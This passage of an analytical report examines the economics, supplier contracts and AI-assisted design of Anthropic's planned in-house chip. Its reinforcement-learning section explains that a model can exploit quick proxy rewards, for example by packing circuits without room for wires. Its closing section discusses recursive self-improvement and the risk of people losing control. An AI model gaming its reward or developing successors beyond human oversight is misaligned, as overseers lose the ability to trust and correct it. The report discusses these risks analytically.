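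With free chips, Anthropic spends 40 cents, but it still needs $4.90 of revenue to be left with $4.50. A free chip therefore has to do at least 89% as much work with the same electricity, or Anthropic loses more in sales than it saves on chips. When computing earns far more than it costs, how much work a chip can do matters more than its price. The 60–40 split is invented, and Anthropic has many costs besides compute, but the result doesn't depend much on either.

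By the same calculation, if Anthropic's chip did 10% more work with the same electricity, it would bring in another 55 cents, almost as much as the chips cost. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar case for Jalapeño, saying OpenAI could "serve more intelligence with greater efficiency" by designing more of its own system, AI News reported. OpenAI's tests of Jalapeño against Nvidia's Blackwell chips support this. Huang is right that a cheap but mediocre chip is a poor investment, but Jalapeño is good evidence that a newcomer can do better. Anthropic's chip, however, would have to compete with the accelerators of 2028.

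Other sceptics doubt that a small team can make a company independent of its suppliers. TechSpot argued in 2025 that OpenAI would probably need a significantly larger team to become fully self-reliant in accelerators. The same applies to Anthropic, although it has never said it wants to replace its suppliers. A larger team would raise the design cost, but AI tools that shorten the work could lower it.

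Anthropic might also recover the money through lower prices from its suppliers, even if it makes little use of the chip. It spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, so a 1.25% price cut across all its suppliers would save $500 million in one year. Suppliers might offer that discount to a customer with a credible chip of its own, but they have less reason to while the chip is only a design and Anthropic needs all the capacity they can deliver.

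## October and November 2026: what the chip effort means for Amazon and Google

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, along with many of the underlying contracts. The documents show that Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power, own part of the company and have offered it more money. The two companies also compete with Anthropic and buy its models. An Anthropic chip could affect all these ties, but long contracts limit how much it could change before the 2030s.

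Anthropic openly acknowledges its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In passages that Forlini quotes, it calls the relationship "multifaceted and complex" and warns that the three companies may "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies". Anthropic names four families of chips that run Claude, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026): Trainium, TPUs, and the GPUs of Nvidia and AMD. The list doesn't include Anthropic's own chip because it doesn't exist yet.

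### What Anthropic has promised to spend

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic has agreed to spend minimum amounts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". The Google and Amazon contracts have a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay any shortfall at the end, subject to some exceptions. If the minimum were $100 billion and Anthropic had used only $90 billion of computing, it would owe the other $10 billion.

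Anthropic raised some of the figures in an amended prospectus on 2 November. The cloud minimums below come from that version, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Broadcom figure is from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), and the last two rows are from Zinner.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
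|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom, TPU leases | $161.2 billion | Five years | A default can make much of the rent due at once |
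| Google and others, more TPUs | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, deployment and price |
| SpaceX, Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 |

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases total $437.4 billion, so they probably make up nearly all of that amount.

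Much of the rest is less certain. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027.

### Why the published totals differ

Within three weeks of the filing, the press had published at least five totals for Anthropic's commitments:

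| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of signed agreements and the estimate for TPUs from 2028 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Parekh and others, late October | Commitments to each partner, including $161 billion of Broadcom leases |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, 2 November | All compute and infrastructure commitments |
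| $900.9 billion | Amended prospectus, 10 November | The same, updated |

Global Data Center Hub explains that reporters had to calculate their own totals in October because Anthropic had left its official total blank. Forlini's total is the lowest. She writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion on 31 December 2025, but that date must be wrong, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started.

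Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, starts from $475 billion of cloud purchases. Kahn probably reached the article's $750 billion figure by adding $125.2 billion for leased TPUs and $150 billion for later TPUs, which brings the total to $750.2 billion.

Parekh, Downing and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, all give about $800 billion. Parekh uses $161 billion for the Broadcom leases instead of $125.2 billion, a change that would bring Kahn's total to $786 billion and close most of the gap. The extra $36 billion may be interest, since Forlini says the lower figure excludes it.

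The November totals are Anthropic's own, and they cover more. AIStockWire reports that the latest total includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed but that hadn't started by 30 September, as well as commitments it signed after that date. Some of these leases are for data centres and could still fall through if a landlord can't get financing or permits. Anthropic had also signed new agreements, and Google's minimum alone was $6.8 billion higher than in the October filing.

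The $441.7 billion is more useful than any of these totals for judging what the chip can change, because Anthropic owes that money whether or not the chip succeeds.

### Amazon and Google as investors

Amazon's stake in Anthropic has grown much faster than its sales to Anthropic. In April, Amazon valued the stake at about $74 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. By the end of September the figure was $238.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026). That is more than twice the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon over ten years.

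Amazon has agreed not to own more than 12% of Anthropic, and Google's limit is 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own limit, which suggests that the limits protect the investors at least as much as Anthropic. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of old interest-free loans that were supposed to turn into shares, because converting them would have taken it over 12%.

The cap does little to limit Amazon's gains, because the loans can convert into shares and so rise in value as Anthropic does. Amazon valued its convertible notes at $146.2 billion in September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion.

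Amazon also bought about $5 billion of shares under its April agreement and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. In April, Amazon had announced up to $20 billion more. The number of chips needed for each step is blacked out in the public contract.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. That figure apparently includes about $10 billion that Google has already invested. Zinner writes that Anthropic has until December 2030 to ask for up to $20 billion more, provided it meets targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months and conditions in certain computing contracts. If it misses a revenue target, Google can defer the money. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past.

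Google's parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish the value of its Anthropic stake. Cape Fear Advisors' percentages imply that all of Alphabet's holdings in private companies were worth roughly $125 billion, so the stake can't have been worth more than that.

Amazon and Google cannot vote against the chip because they hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this class of shares as held mainly by "strategic business partners". Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

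The funding terms give Amazon and Google little influence over the project. If Anthropic took Trainium capacity more slowly because it had its own chip, Amazon's next $5 billion might arrive later. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost four times the $35 billion that the two companies were still offering.

### Broadcom's loans and its work for OpenAI

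Broadcom leases TPUs to a subsidiary of Anthropic for a quarterly fee and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of those fees as notes, which are promises to pay later. This arrangement gives Anthropic more time to pay but no cash.

The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with these notes and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. Notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest, which would raise that total to about $1.90 billion.

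This borrowing is expensive for a company with so much cash, so the notes look more like a reserve than something Anthropic plans to use. Anthropic didn't expect to issue any before its share offering, according to a 1 October Reuters report on KSL, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The notes could be converted into Anthropic shares, which would make Broadcom a part-owner as well as a lender.

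Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Broadcom helps Google develop the TPU and was OpenAI's partner on Jalapeño. If the October press reports are right, it will be the design partner for Anthropic's chip too.

Broadcom would then have less to fear from that chip than Google does. If Anthropic eventually used its own chips in place of TPUs, Broadcom would lose some TPU business but earn fees on the replacement, while Google would only lose business. Broadcom also has a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy, because it expects Anthropic to be its largest customer for AI computing in 2027.

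One obvious danger of the arrangement for Anthropic is that Broadcom's engineers would know the plans of three competing AI developers. Chip design firms normally handle this with confidentiality agreements and separate teams, and they would soon lose customers if they didn't.

The other danger, competition for Broadcom's resources, is harder to remove. Broadcom's supply of experienced engineers and its access to factories and memory are limited. If the next TPU, the next OpenAI chip and Anthropic's first chip all needed the same engineers in the same month, Anthropic's batch of 200,000 would probably not come first. Anthropic could use another design partner, but it would still owe Broadcom $161.2 billion for TPUs.

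### What the chip could replace

If Anthropic's chip arrived at the start of 2028, the company's minimum spending commitment to Google would have more than five and a half years left, and its commitment to Amazon more than eight. If the spending were spread evenly, Anthropic would still owe each of them about $92 billion. It would owe more if the contracts require less spending in the early years, which is likely because the data centres take time to build.

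These minimums affect whether the chip pays for itself. Suppose a job costs $100 on Trainium and $90 on Anthropic's chip. If Anthropic has already used its minimum with Amazon, moving the job to its own chip saves $10. If it hasn't, it still owes Amazon the $100, so moving the job adds $90 to its total spending.

The chip can therefore save money only on work beyond the minimums. The Google and Amazon minimums together average about $27.5 billion a year, and the Broadcom leases add about $32 billion a year. The total is roughly one and a half times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026.

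If Anthropic keeps growing, it will need far more computing than this by 2028. If its computing bill only doubled from the third quarter's rate, it would reach about $79 billion a year by late 2027, and some of that would go to other suppliers. A first chip would then add to Anthropic's supply of Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips and replace few of them.

If growth stalls, Anthropic may not need the chip. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, while Anthropic has to keep paying its suppliers. In a slump, the chip would be one of the easiest projects to cancel, since no published contract commits Anthropic to making it.

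The Nvidia GPUs that Anthropic uses through SpaceX are the easiest part of its computing supply to replace. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, and from early 2027 Anthropic can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic's own chip replaced any outside supply in 2028, it would probably hurt Nvidia and SpaceX before Amazon or Google. But SpaceX can end the agreements too, and the capacity may be gone by then.

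**Better prices**

An Anthropic chip could help the company get lower prices on purchases whose prices are still open, but it can't lower the minimums Anthropic has already agreed to. Anthropic's estimate of $125–150 billion for TPUs from 2028 depends partly on price, and a 0.4% discount on the lower figure would cover the estimated $500 million cost of designing a chip.

Google may see little reason to offer even that, because Anthropic has already committed to buying these TPUs and its own chip is still a design. The threat will be more convincing when Anthropic decides whether to buy Trainium generations after the fourth, or when its first Broadcom leases end in the early 2030s. By then Anthropic may have a second chip and several years of measurements.

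### Where the chips would go

Anthropic has begun to move into its own data centres under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, though other companies find the land and electricity, and build and run the centres. Anthropic leases the chips separately. The first centre opened in 2026, and the prospectus names Fluidstack as one of the developers and operators.

Anthropic aims "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", so it commits to a building before choosing the chips. Global Data Center Hub argues that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. Those could include Anthropic's own chips, which then wouldn't need space in an Amazon or Google data centre.

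In practice, Anthropic has less choice, because the builders have to plan the cooling early and Anthropic says it secures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it is available. For chips that start work in mid-2028, it would have to reserve space in the first half of 2027, probably before it had tested a first sample. If the chip then needed a respin, Anthropic could have to pay for an empty hall or fill it with TPUs at short notice.

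Anthropic would also have to finance its own chips differently. When it leases TPUs, Broadcom provides the hardware and Anthropic pays over five years. For its own chips, it would have to buy them from a factory or find a leasing company willing to own chips that only Anthropic can use. A lender would have trouble reselling such chips if Anthropic stopped paying, so it would probably charge more. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, although it expects to buy more of its infrastructure in the future.

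Anthropic Direct suits later generations of the chip better. Some of the agreements for power and data centres last 20 years, while the Broadcom leases last five, so a building could hold four sets of chips in turn. The lease on TPUs that arrive in 2027 would end in 2032, and a second- or third-generation Anthropic chip could then replace them without breaking any contract.

Electricity gives Anthropic another reason to want an efficient chip in these buildings. Some of them will have their own gas-fired power plants, and Anthropic has agreed to pay for the fuel with no cap on the price. A chip that did the same work with less power would cut Anthropic's fuel bill there, whereas in a cloud provider's data centre, the provider may absorb part of a rise in fuel costs.

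So far, though, Anthropic Direct has reduced the company's dependence on Google's cloud but not on Google's chips, because the $125.2 billion lease is for TPUs. Anthropic could rely less on Google's chips only by using its own chip or more chips from Nvidia, AMD or a start-up like Fractile.

### Sharing plans with a customer that designs chips

Anthropic's engineers help Amazon design Trainium, and until 2026 Amazon had little reason to hide its plans from them. Now, an engineer who learns in a Trainium meeting that a certain circuit wastes power could save Anthropic's chip team months of work, even without copying anything.

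Amazon would hurt itself by ending these meetings, because Anthropic is Trainium's most important user and finds problems that few other customers would notice. Amazon is more likely to become selective about what it shares. Anthropic's kernel writers need to know exactly how a finished chip behaves, and Amazon can tell them that without revealing much about the next one. Discussions about chips three or four years away are more sensitive, and Anthropic has the most influence in those discussions.

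Anthropic also has a reason to keep ideas from its suppliers. If it plans to put an unusual number format into its own chip, it won't want to ask for the same format in Trainium. But Claude will run mostly on TPUs and Trainium for years, so Anthropic would lose more than its suppliers would if it kept all its best ideas for a chip that handles a small part of the work.

Companies usually handle such conflicts by separating people. Anthropic could bar its chip designers from seeing Amazon's and Google's future plans and let only the kernel teams attend those meetings. This would be difficult with a team as small as 15, and it would weaken co-design, which depends on the chip designers learning from the people who know Trainium and TPUs best. Separation is harder still at the top, because one executive, Bradbury, oversees both chip purchasing and Salek, who used to run Google's chip team.

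Google and Amazon have designed their own accelerators for years while still buying Nvidia's, which is an encouraging precedent. However, neither is known to have worked as closely on the design of Nvidia's chips as Anthropic has on Trainium's.

### How much Amazon and Google stand to lose

Google kept signing contracts with Anthropic after August, which is a good indication of how it sees the chip. It knew about the chip team by then, and later that month it learned that Salek was joining Anthropic. Sean reports that the two companies still amended their cloud agreement through October and raised the minimum. A supplier that expected its customer to leave soon might also want a larger minimum, but Anthropic would have had little reason to agree to one if it planned to leave.

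The sums are also small for companies of this size. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's minimum is worth about 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue each year and 1.5% of Amazon's. It matters more to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, where it makes up about 19% of the work customers have ordered but AWS has yet to deliver.

Amazon could gain if the chip succeeded. Suppose the chip led Anthropic to cut its AWS spending above the minimum by $1.1 billion a year. A 0.5% rise in Anthropic's value would add about $1.2 billion to Amazon's stake. That gain would be on paper, while the lost revenue would recur each year, but Amazon still has less reason to resist the chip than a supplier with no shares in Anthropic would.

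Some observers describe the chip as a step away from the suppliers. Benzinga (2026) wrote in August that Anthropic wanted to rely less on scarce AI hardware, and The Information had already reported that it wanted more control over its costly computing systems. Both aims would eventually hurt suppliers, including Amazon and Google. Sean, by contrast, considers the minimums some of the cloud companies' safest income for building AI data centres, although the companies must deliver the capacity before they get paid.

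The financial analysts who commented on Anthropic's contracts were more concerned about the financing than about its chip. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two AI companies earning enough to support it all. Amazon and Google would lose far more if Anthropic couldn't pay than if its chip succeeded.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes said that Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller AI company because it buys computing from so many suppliers. That is a reason for Anthropic to keep Amazon and Google as suppliers even if its own chip turns out well.

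Amazon has more to lose than Google in one respect, because it relies much more on Anthropic to show that its Trainium chips can run a leading model. Google designs TPUs for its own Gemini models and would still have a demanding user for them if Anthropic left. AIStockWire's figures imply that OpenAI has committed about $138 billion to Amazon. OpenAI could therefore reduce Amazon's reliance on Anthropic, but only if it runs a good part of its work on Trainium.

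## November 2026: Claude's part in designing the chip

Anthropic's 15 chip engineers use Claude in their design work and estimate that it can shorten chip design time compared with the usual methods at Nvidia and AMD. The company told prospective investors about this, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*, published on 3 November 2026, about a week after Anthropic filed its prospectus. 钛媒体's *Anthropic据报利用Claude模型辅助自研芯片设计* adds that the company did so at recent investor meetings.

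### What the engineers compared

Published accounts of the estimate give no percentage or number of months. EconoTimes says it is based on estimates of how Nvidia and AMD work, not on measurements of how long equivalent projects took. Anthropic's side of the comparison must also be partly a forecast, because its chip is unfinished.

Anthropic also plans to do less of the work itself than Nvidia does, leaving most of the final layout to a partner and buying some standard circuits, so its engineers might finish their share sooner than Nvidia's even without Claude. Nvidia is studying AI for chip design too, so Anthropic may not be competing against Nvidia's traditional workflow.

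Anthropic was trying to sell shares to its audience, and its main product is Claude, so it had a reason to present Claude's skills favourably. The engineers are still well placed to notice when a task that used to take a week takes a day. Their estimate is reasonable evidence that Claude helps with individual tasks, but weak evidence about how long a whole chip will take.

A social media post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) suggests that 15 people are enough "when the model does the design work". That leaves out the outside firms Anthropic plans to use, and the team has reportedly said only that Claude speeds up the work. The post also says the chips would both train and run Claude. If so, the first chip would be harder to design than the inference chip SiliconANGLE predicted in August.

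### Teaching Claude to design chips

Anthropic was hiring people to teach Claude this skill three weeks before it confirmed the chip team. A job listing of 13 July, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), offers $500,000 to $850,000 a year. Applicants should have taped out chips, and even the lowest salary is above the $485,000 maximum for the engineers who design the chip.

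The job is in the group that trains Claude to write code, and the listing doesn't mention Anthropic's own chip. The researcher's work would go into training Claude models for release, so other chip companies could probably use the same skill.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Anthropic wants the researcher to build practice environments for RTL, verification and physical design, each with a task, tools and a way to score the result. For RTL, an environment might give Claude a specification and run the code it writes through tests it hasn't seen. For verification, engineers could plant faults in a working design and reward Claude for writing tests that find them. For physical design, the score could depend on a block's speed, size and power use after layout.

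Training Claude to do this is difficult because chip design software is slow. Suppose that laying out a block properly takes ten hours and roughly estimating the result takes one minute. If Claude makes 100,000 practice attempts, scoring them all with full layouts would take a million machine-hours, while estimates would take fewer than 1,700. The listing is therefore for someone who can reduce the wait for design tools and develop "proxy rewards", which are scores that are quick to compute and are used in place of the real one.

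A model can learn to exploit a proxy. If the score is an estimate of total wire length, for instance, Claude might pack the circuits so tightly that it leaves no room for the wires. Engineers can limit this by checking some of the attempts with the full software, but that software is slow, so they have to decide how many to check.

The basic method works, at least with small models. *RTL-Interact* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that learned to write RTL while using design tools. It first learned from the answers of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on a difficult benchmark by about six percentage points to 48.7%, two points above DeepSeek-V3.2's score.

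### Writing the logic

That benchmark was Nvidia's Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems, or CVDP. Verilog is a common language for writing RTL. Engineers wrote the benchmark's 783 problems, which fall into 13 categories, according to *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026). The paper explains that RTL is hard for language models partly because specifications often omit details, so a model may have to work out how many bits a value needs or what the circuit should do after a reset.

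Earlier benchmarks, such as VerilogEval, mostly used small, self-contained problems. According to *ACE-RTL* (2026), CVDP's problem statements and code are several orders of magnitude longer than VerilogEval's. The RTL-Interact model scored 77% on VerilogEval's specification problems, well above its CVDP score.

Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026), in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, tested leading models on CVDP in March. Some of its problems call for a single answer. Others are for agents, which can open files, run a simulation and correct their work. The researchers gave models the second group both ways, once with all the files in the prompt and once with tools:

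| Model | Single-answer problems | Agent problems, without tools | Agent problems, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59% | 47% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 37% | 43% |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 50% | 42% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 34% | 22% |

Tools helped Claude and OpenAI's model but made the other two worse. Gemini's performance recovered when its instructions required it to read every file, plan its changes and check them before finishing. Even then, in most failures the agent finished normally but submitted a faulty design. Gemini had run a simulation in 64% of its correct attempts and 41% of its wrong ones. The agent has to simulate the circuit to check that it behaves correctly, because a compiler can only confirm that the code is valid Verilog.

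These scores probably understate what Claude can do now. Anthropic's July listing mentions two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. A new version of CVDP, released on 8 June, is better suited to agents and includes a set-up for testing Claude Code, according to Si2's *Summary and key improvements in CVDP 1.1.0*.

The RTL-Interact model solved 49% of the CVDP problems on a single try and 69% at least once in five tries. But a design team gains from the extra tries only if it can tell which of the five designs is right.

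### Verification

Models are worse at checking whether a chip design is correct than at writing one. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), which introduced Nvidia's CVDP benchmark, found that models did substantially worse at writing tests and assertions than at writing RTL. An assertion is a precise statement of something the circuit must always do. This weakness matters a great deal for Anthropic because verification takes about half the time of a typical project.

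*AgentDV* (2026) describes a system that guides a model through writing, running and correcting tests. Without the system, Claude failed to set up a usable test environment for any of the circuit blocks in the trial. With it, at least 90% of Claude's tests ran successfully on six of nine blocks. Claude also scored 100% on a serial port and 91% on a timer, both simple blocks from an open-source security chip called OpenTitan. It scored only 55% on OpenTitan's more complicated encryption and authentication blocks.

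A high pass rate can be misleading, though, because tests that exercise little of the design can pass easily and find few problems. On another authentication block, 73% of the Qwen model's tests ran successfully, compared with 36% of Claude's. But Claude's tests exercised 61% of the lines of RTL, and Qwen's only 40%.

The benchmarks have the same weakness. *GateTruth* (2026) describes an audit of the tests for 46 benchmark designs. The auditors planted small errors in each correct design and checked whether its tests caught them. The median set of tests caught 74% of the errors, and only 13 of the 46 sets caught at least 95%. In one further case, the supposedly correct design failed its own tests. The rates for individual designs are rough because half of the designs had no more than about ten planted errors, but the overall result is clear enough. Some AI-written designs that pass a benchmark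 must be wrong, and a model trained with such tests would be rewarded for faulty circuits.

The auditors couldn't check CVDP this way, because Nvidia keeps its reference solutions private so they don't end up in models' training data.

If Claude wrote both the RTL and its tests, the same mistake could appear in both, and the tests would still pass. For example, Claude might misread a specification that says a counter stops at 255, and have the counter go back to zero in both the circuit and the tests. A person or a different model should therefore write some of the tests independently.

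Formal verification is a better safeguard because a separate program does the proof. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reviews systems in which a language model suggests what to prove and how, then helps explain any counterexample the prover finds. A bad suggestion can waste time, but it can't make the prover accept a false statement.

It can, however, lead the prover to confirm something useless. Engineers might want to prove that a memory controller answers every request within four clock ticks. If a model leaves out the time limit, a controller that answers after a million ticks also satisfies the assertion. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) lists missing time limits and references to the wrong signals among the common errors of earlier systems. The paper's agent first searches the design for the right signals, then writes assertions,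 sends them to a commercial prover and uses the results to correct them, for up to three rounds. Each of these parts improved the results, but an engineer still has to judge whether the proven statements are the ones that matter.

### Layout and the AlphaChip dispute

AI has a longer and more disputed history in physical design. Google announced a reinforcement-learning method for chip layout in 2020 and published it in *Nature* in 2021. The method, later named AlphaChip, handles only one step in physical design, placing the large blocks on a chip, such as its memories.

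Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the system produced "superhuman chip layouts" for three successive generations of Google's TPU. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google claims the system saved thousands of hours of human effort on each generation, and has also used it for its Axion processors.

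Other researchers doubted the results. According to *Communications of the ACM*, Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, presented tests in March 2023 in which the method did not perform as Google had claimed. Igor Markov, who worked for the design software company Synopsys, published a critical review of the evidence. *Nature* opened an investigation and corrected the paper. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, it also published an addendum disclosing that Google had used position data from commercial design software. A method that starts from another program's layout may owe part of its success to that program.

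Google replied in November 2024 with *That Chip Has Sailed*. In it, Google objects that one of the three studies in Markov's review was an unpublished paper he had co-written, which he did not disclose. Google also says that the researchers who failed to reproduce its results skipped "pre-training", in which the system practises on other chips before it starts on a new one, and used much less computing power. According to Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google says *Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024 and found entirely in Google's favour. In September 2024, the chip company MediaTek announced that it would use AlphaChip too.

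The critics weren't satisfied. One of them, Madden, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the question by running AlphaChip on public benchmarks and showing everyone how good it was.

Google's objection about pre-training is serious, since a system that learns from practice will do worse without it. Google's engineers would also be unlikely to keep using a useless tool for generation after generation of an important product. But this shows only that AlphaChip is good enough to use, not that its layouts are better than those of skilled engineers with commercial software. Madden is right that public tests would be the best way to find out.

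AI would help Anthropic most with the quick trial layouts its own engineers plan to make, because a design partner would choose its own tools for the final layout.

### Complete designs by agents

In 2026 several research groups let agents take a design through every stage up to the layout. The agent in *Design Conductor* (2026) took about 12 hours to design a processor that can run Linux. The processor used RISC-V, a free standard for processors, and the agent could compare its design with an existing simulator that shows how any RISC-V processor should behave.

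By May the researchers had a second version, which spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for language-model inference (*Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026). The chip combines an efficient way of calculating attention with TurboQuant, a method for compressing the KV cache. This design is much closer to what Anthropic is making.

*ChipOmni* (2026) describes another agent that turned a specification in ordinary English into a complete layout of a small RISC-V system without human help. The layout contained 224,181 working cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip's logic. It passed the usual checks on timing and manufacturing rules, and its wiring matched the intended circuit.

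This is impressive progress, because a year earlier models had struggled to write single blocks. But ChipOmni's system covers 5.4 square millimetres, less than 1% of the area of the largest accelerators. It has about 41,000 cells per square millimetre, which suggests a manufacturing process roughly 20 years old. A 2-nanometre chip is far denser and has much stricter layout rules.

"Design Conductor" also reports the limits of the system's first version, which was weak at reasoning about architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification. Anthropic's engineers have to write that specification before an agent can use it, and co-design could gain the most from the choice of number formats, memory and links between chips. If Claude has the same weaknesses, it will save the engineers more time implementing design decisions than making good ones.

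Claude might still help the engineers make decisions by letting them test more options. If an agent can produce a rough version of a block in a day, the engineers can compare five designs instead of arguing about one. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, a September 2026 paper, tested agents that had up to an hour per round to design an accelerator, either directly in RTL or in a form of C++ that software converts to RTL. The agents saw only one sample test, and the researchers judged the designs with hidden tests that included unusual cases. Anthropic would need similar precautions if it compared Claude's designs automatically.

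### The time that AI can't save

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best example so far of AI helping design a commercial AI chip, because it has been built and runs language models quickly. SiliconANGLE attributed the chip's nine-month design time to AI tools, but OpenAI also had experienced engineers, and the published accounts don't show how much each contributed.

The nine-month design also took up less than half of the roughly 22 months from its start to the chip's planned first use. If better AI had cut the design time to three months, the total would have fallen by 27%, to 16 months.

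Factories and physical tests take up most of the remaining time. A wafer goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps in a fixed order, and Jalapeño's engineers waited about six months after tapeout to test their first samples. Packaging adds more time, and engineers then have to run the chips for weeks or months to see how many fail. AI can help them interpret the results, but it can't make a chip age faster or get a foundry to move another customer's order.

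By preventing a respin, Claude could save as much time as it would by cutting the design from nine months to three. Few projects avoid a respin, so better verification would be worth more to Anthropic than faster RTL, although the evidence suggests that AI is worse at verification than at writing RTL.

Claude may help most with the software. In November, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had cut the time needed to move to AMD's MI355X chip from as much as 12 months to about three days, and had written almost all of the kernels without help. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, notes that the three days covered only prompt processing for one model. AMD's chip also came with a working compiler and public documentation, which Anthropic's chip won't have at first. Even so, saving anywhere near this much time would remove one of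 the largest burdens of adding another platform. Engineers could start on the kernels in simulation while the factory was still making the first samples.

### Models that improve the chips they run on

Google DeepMind wrote that chips had driven progress in AI and that AlphaChip, in turn, improves chip design. If Claude helps design a better chip, a later version of Claude can run on it more cheaply and perhaps help design the next one.

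Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar process. It says the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, because they delegate more of the work to AI. This doesn't mean they make eight times as much progress, but Anthropic thinks the trend could end in "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but warns that people might lose control of such systems.

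Anthropic strengthened these warnings when it amended its prospectus on 2 November, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It said that AI could improve its models faster than the company could develop and test safeguards for them. It admitted that it had failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research and might do so again. It also said that none of its existing models had crossed the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its safety policy, but that it might soon reach that level, based on internal measurements and what it expected of its next models.

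Anthropic also said it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight. It was considering a change to its safety policy to make sure people stay in control.

IT之家 points out that a sceptic could see all this as publicity, since a prospectus is also meant to attract buyers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads the original prospectus as saying that self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Both criticisms can be partly right, because a company can exaggerate how close it is to a goal and still understate the risks of reaching it.

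The chip adds to this concern, but slowly. Claude can rewrite a kernel and run faster on the same hardware within days, whereas a new chip has to be manufactured and put through a long series of tests. Even if Claude did all the design work, each generation would probably still take about a year to get from a finished design into Anthropic's data centres.
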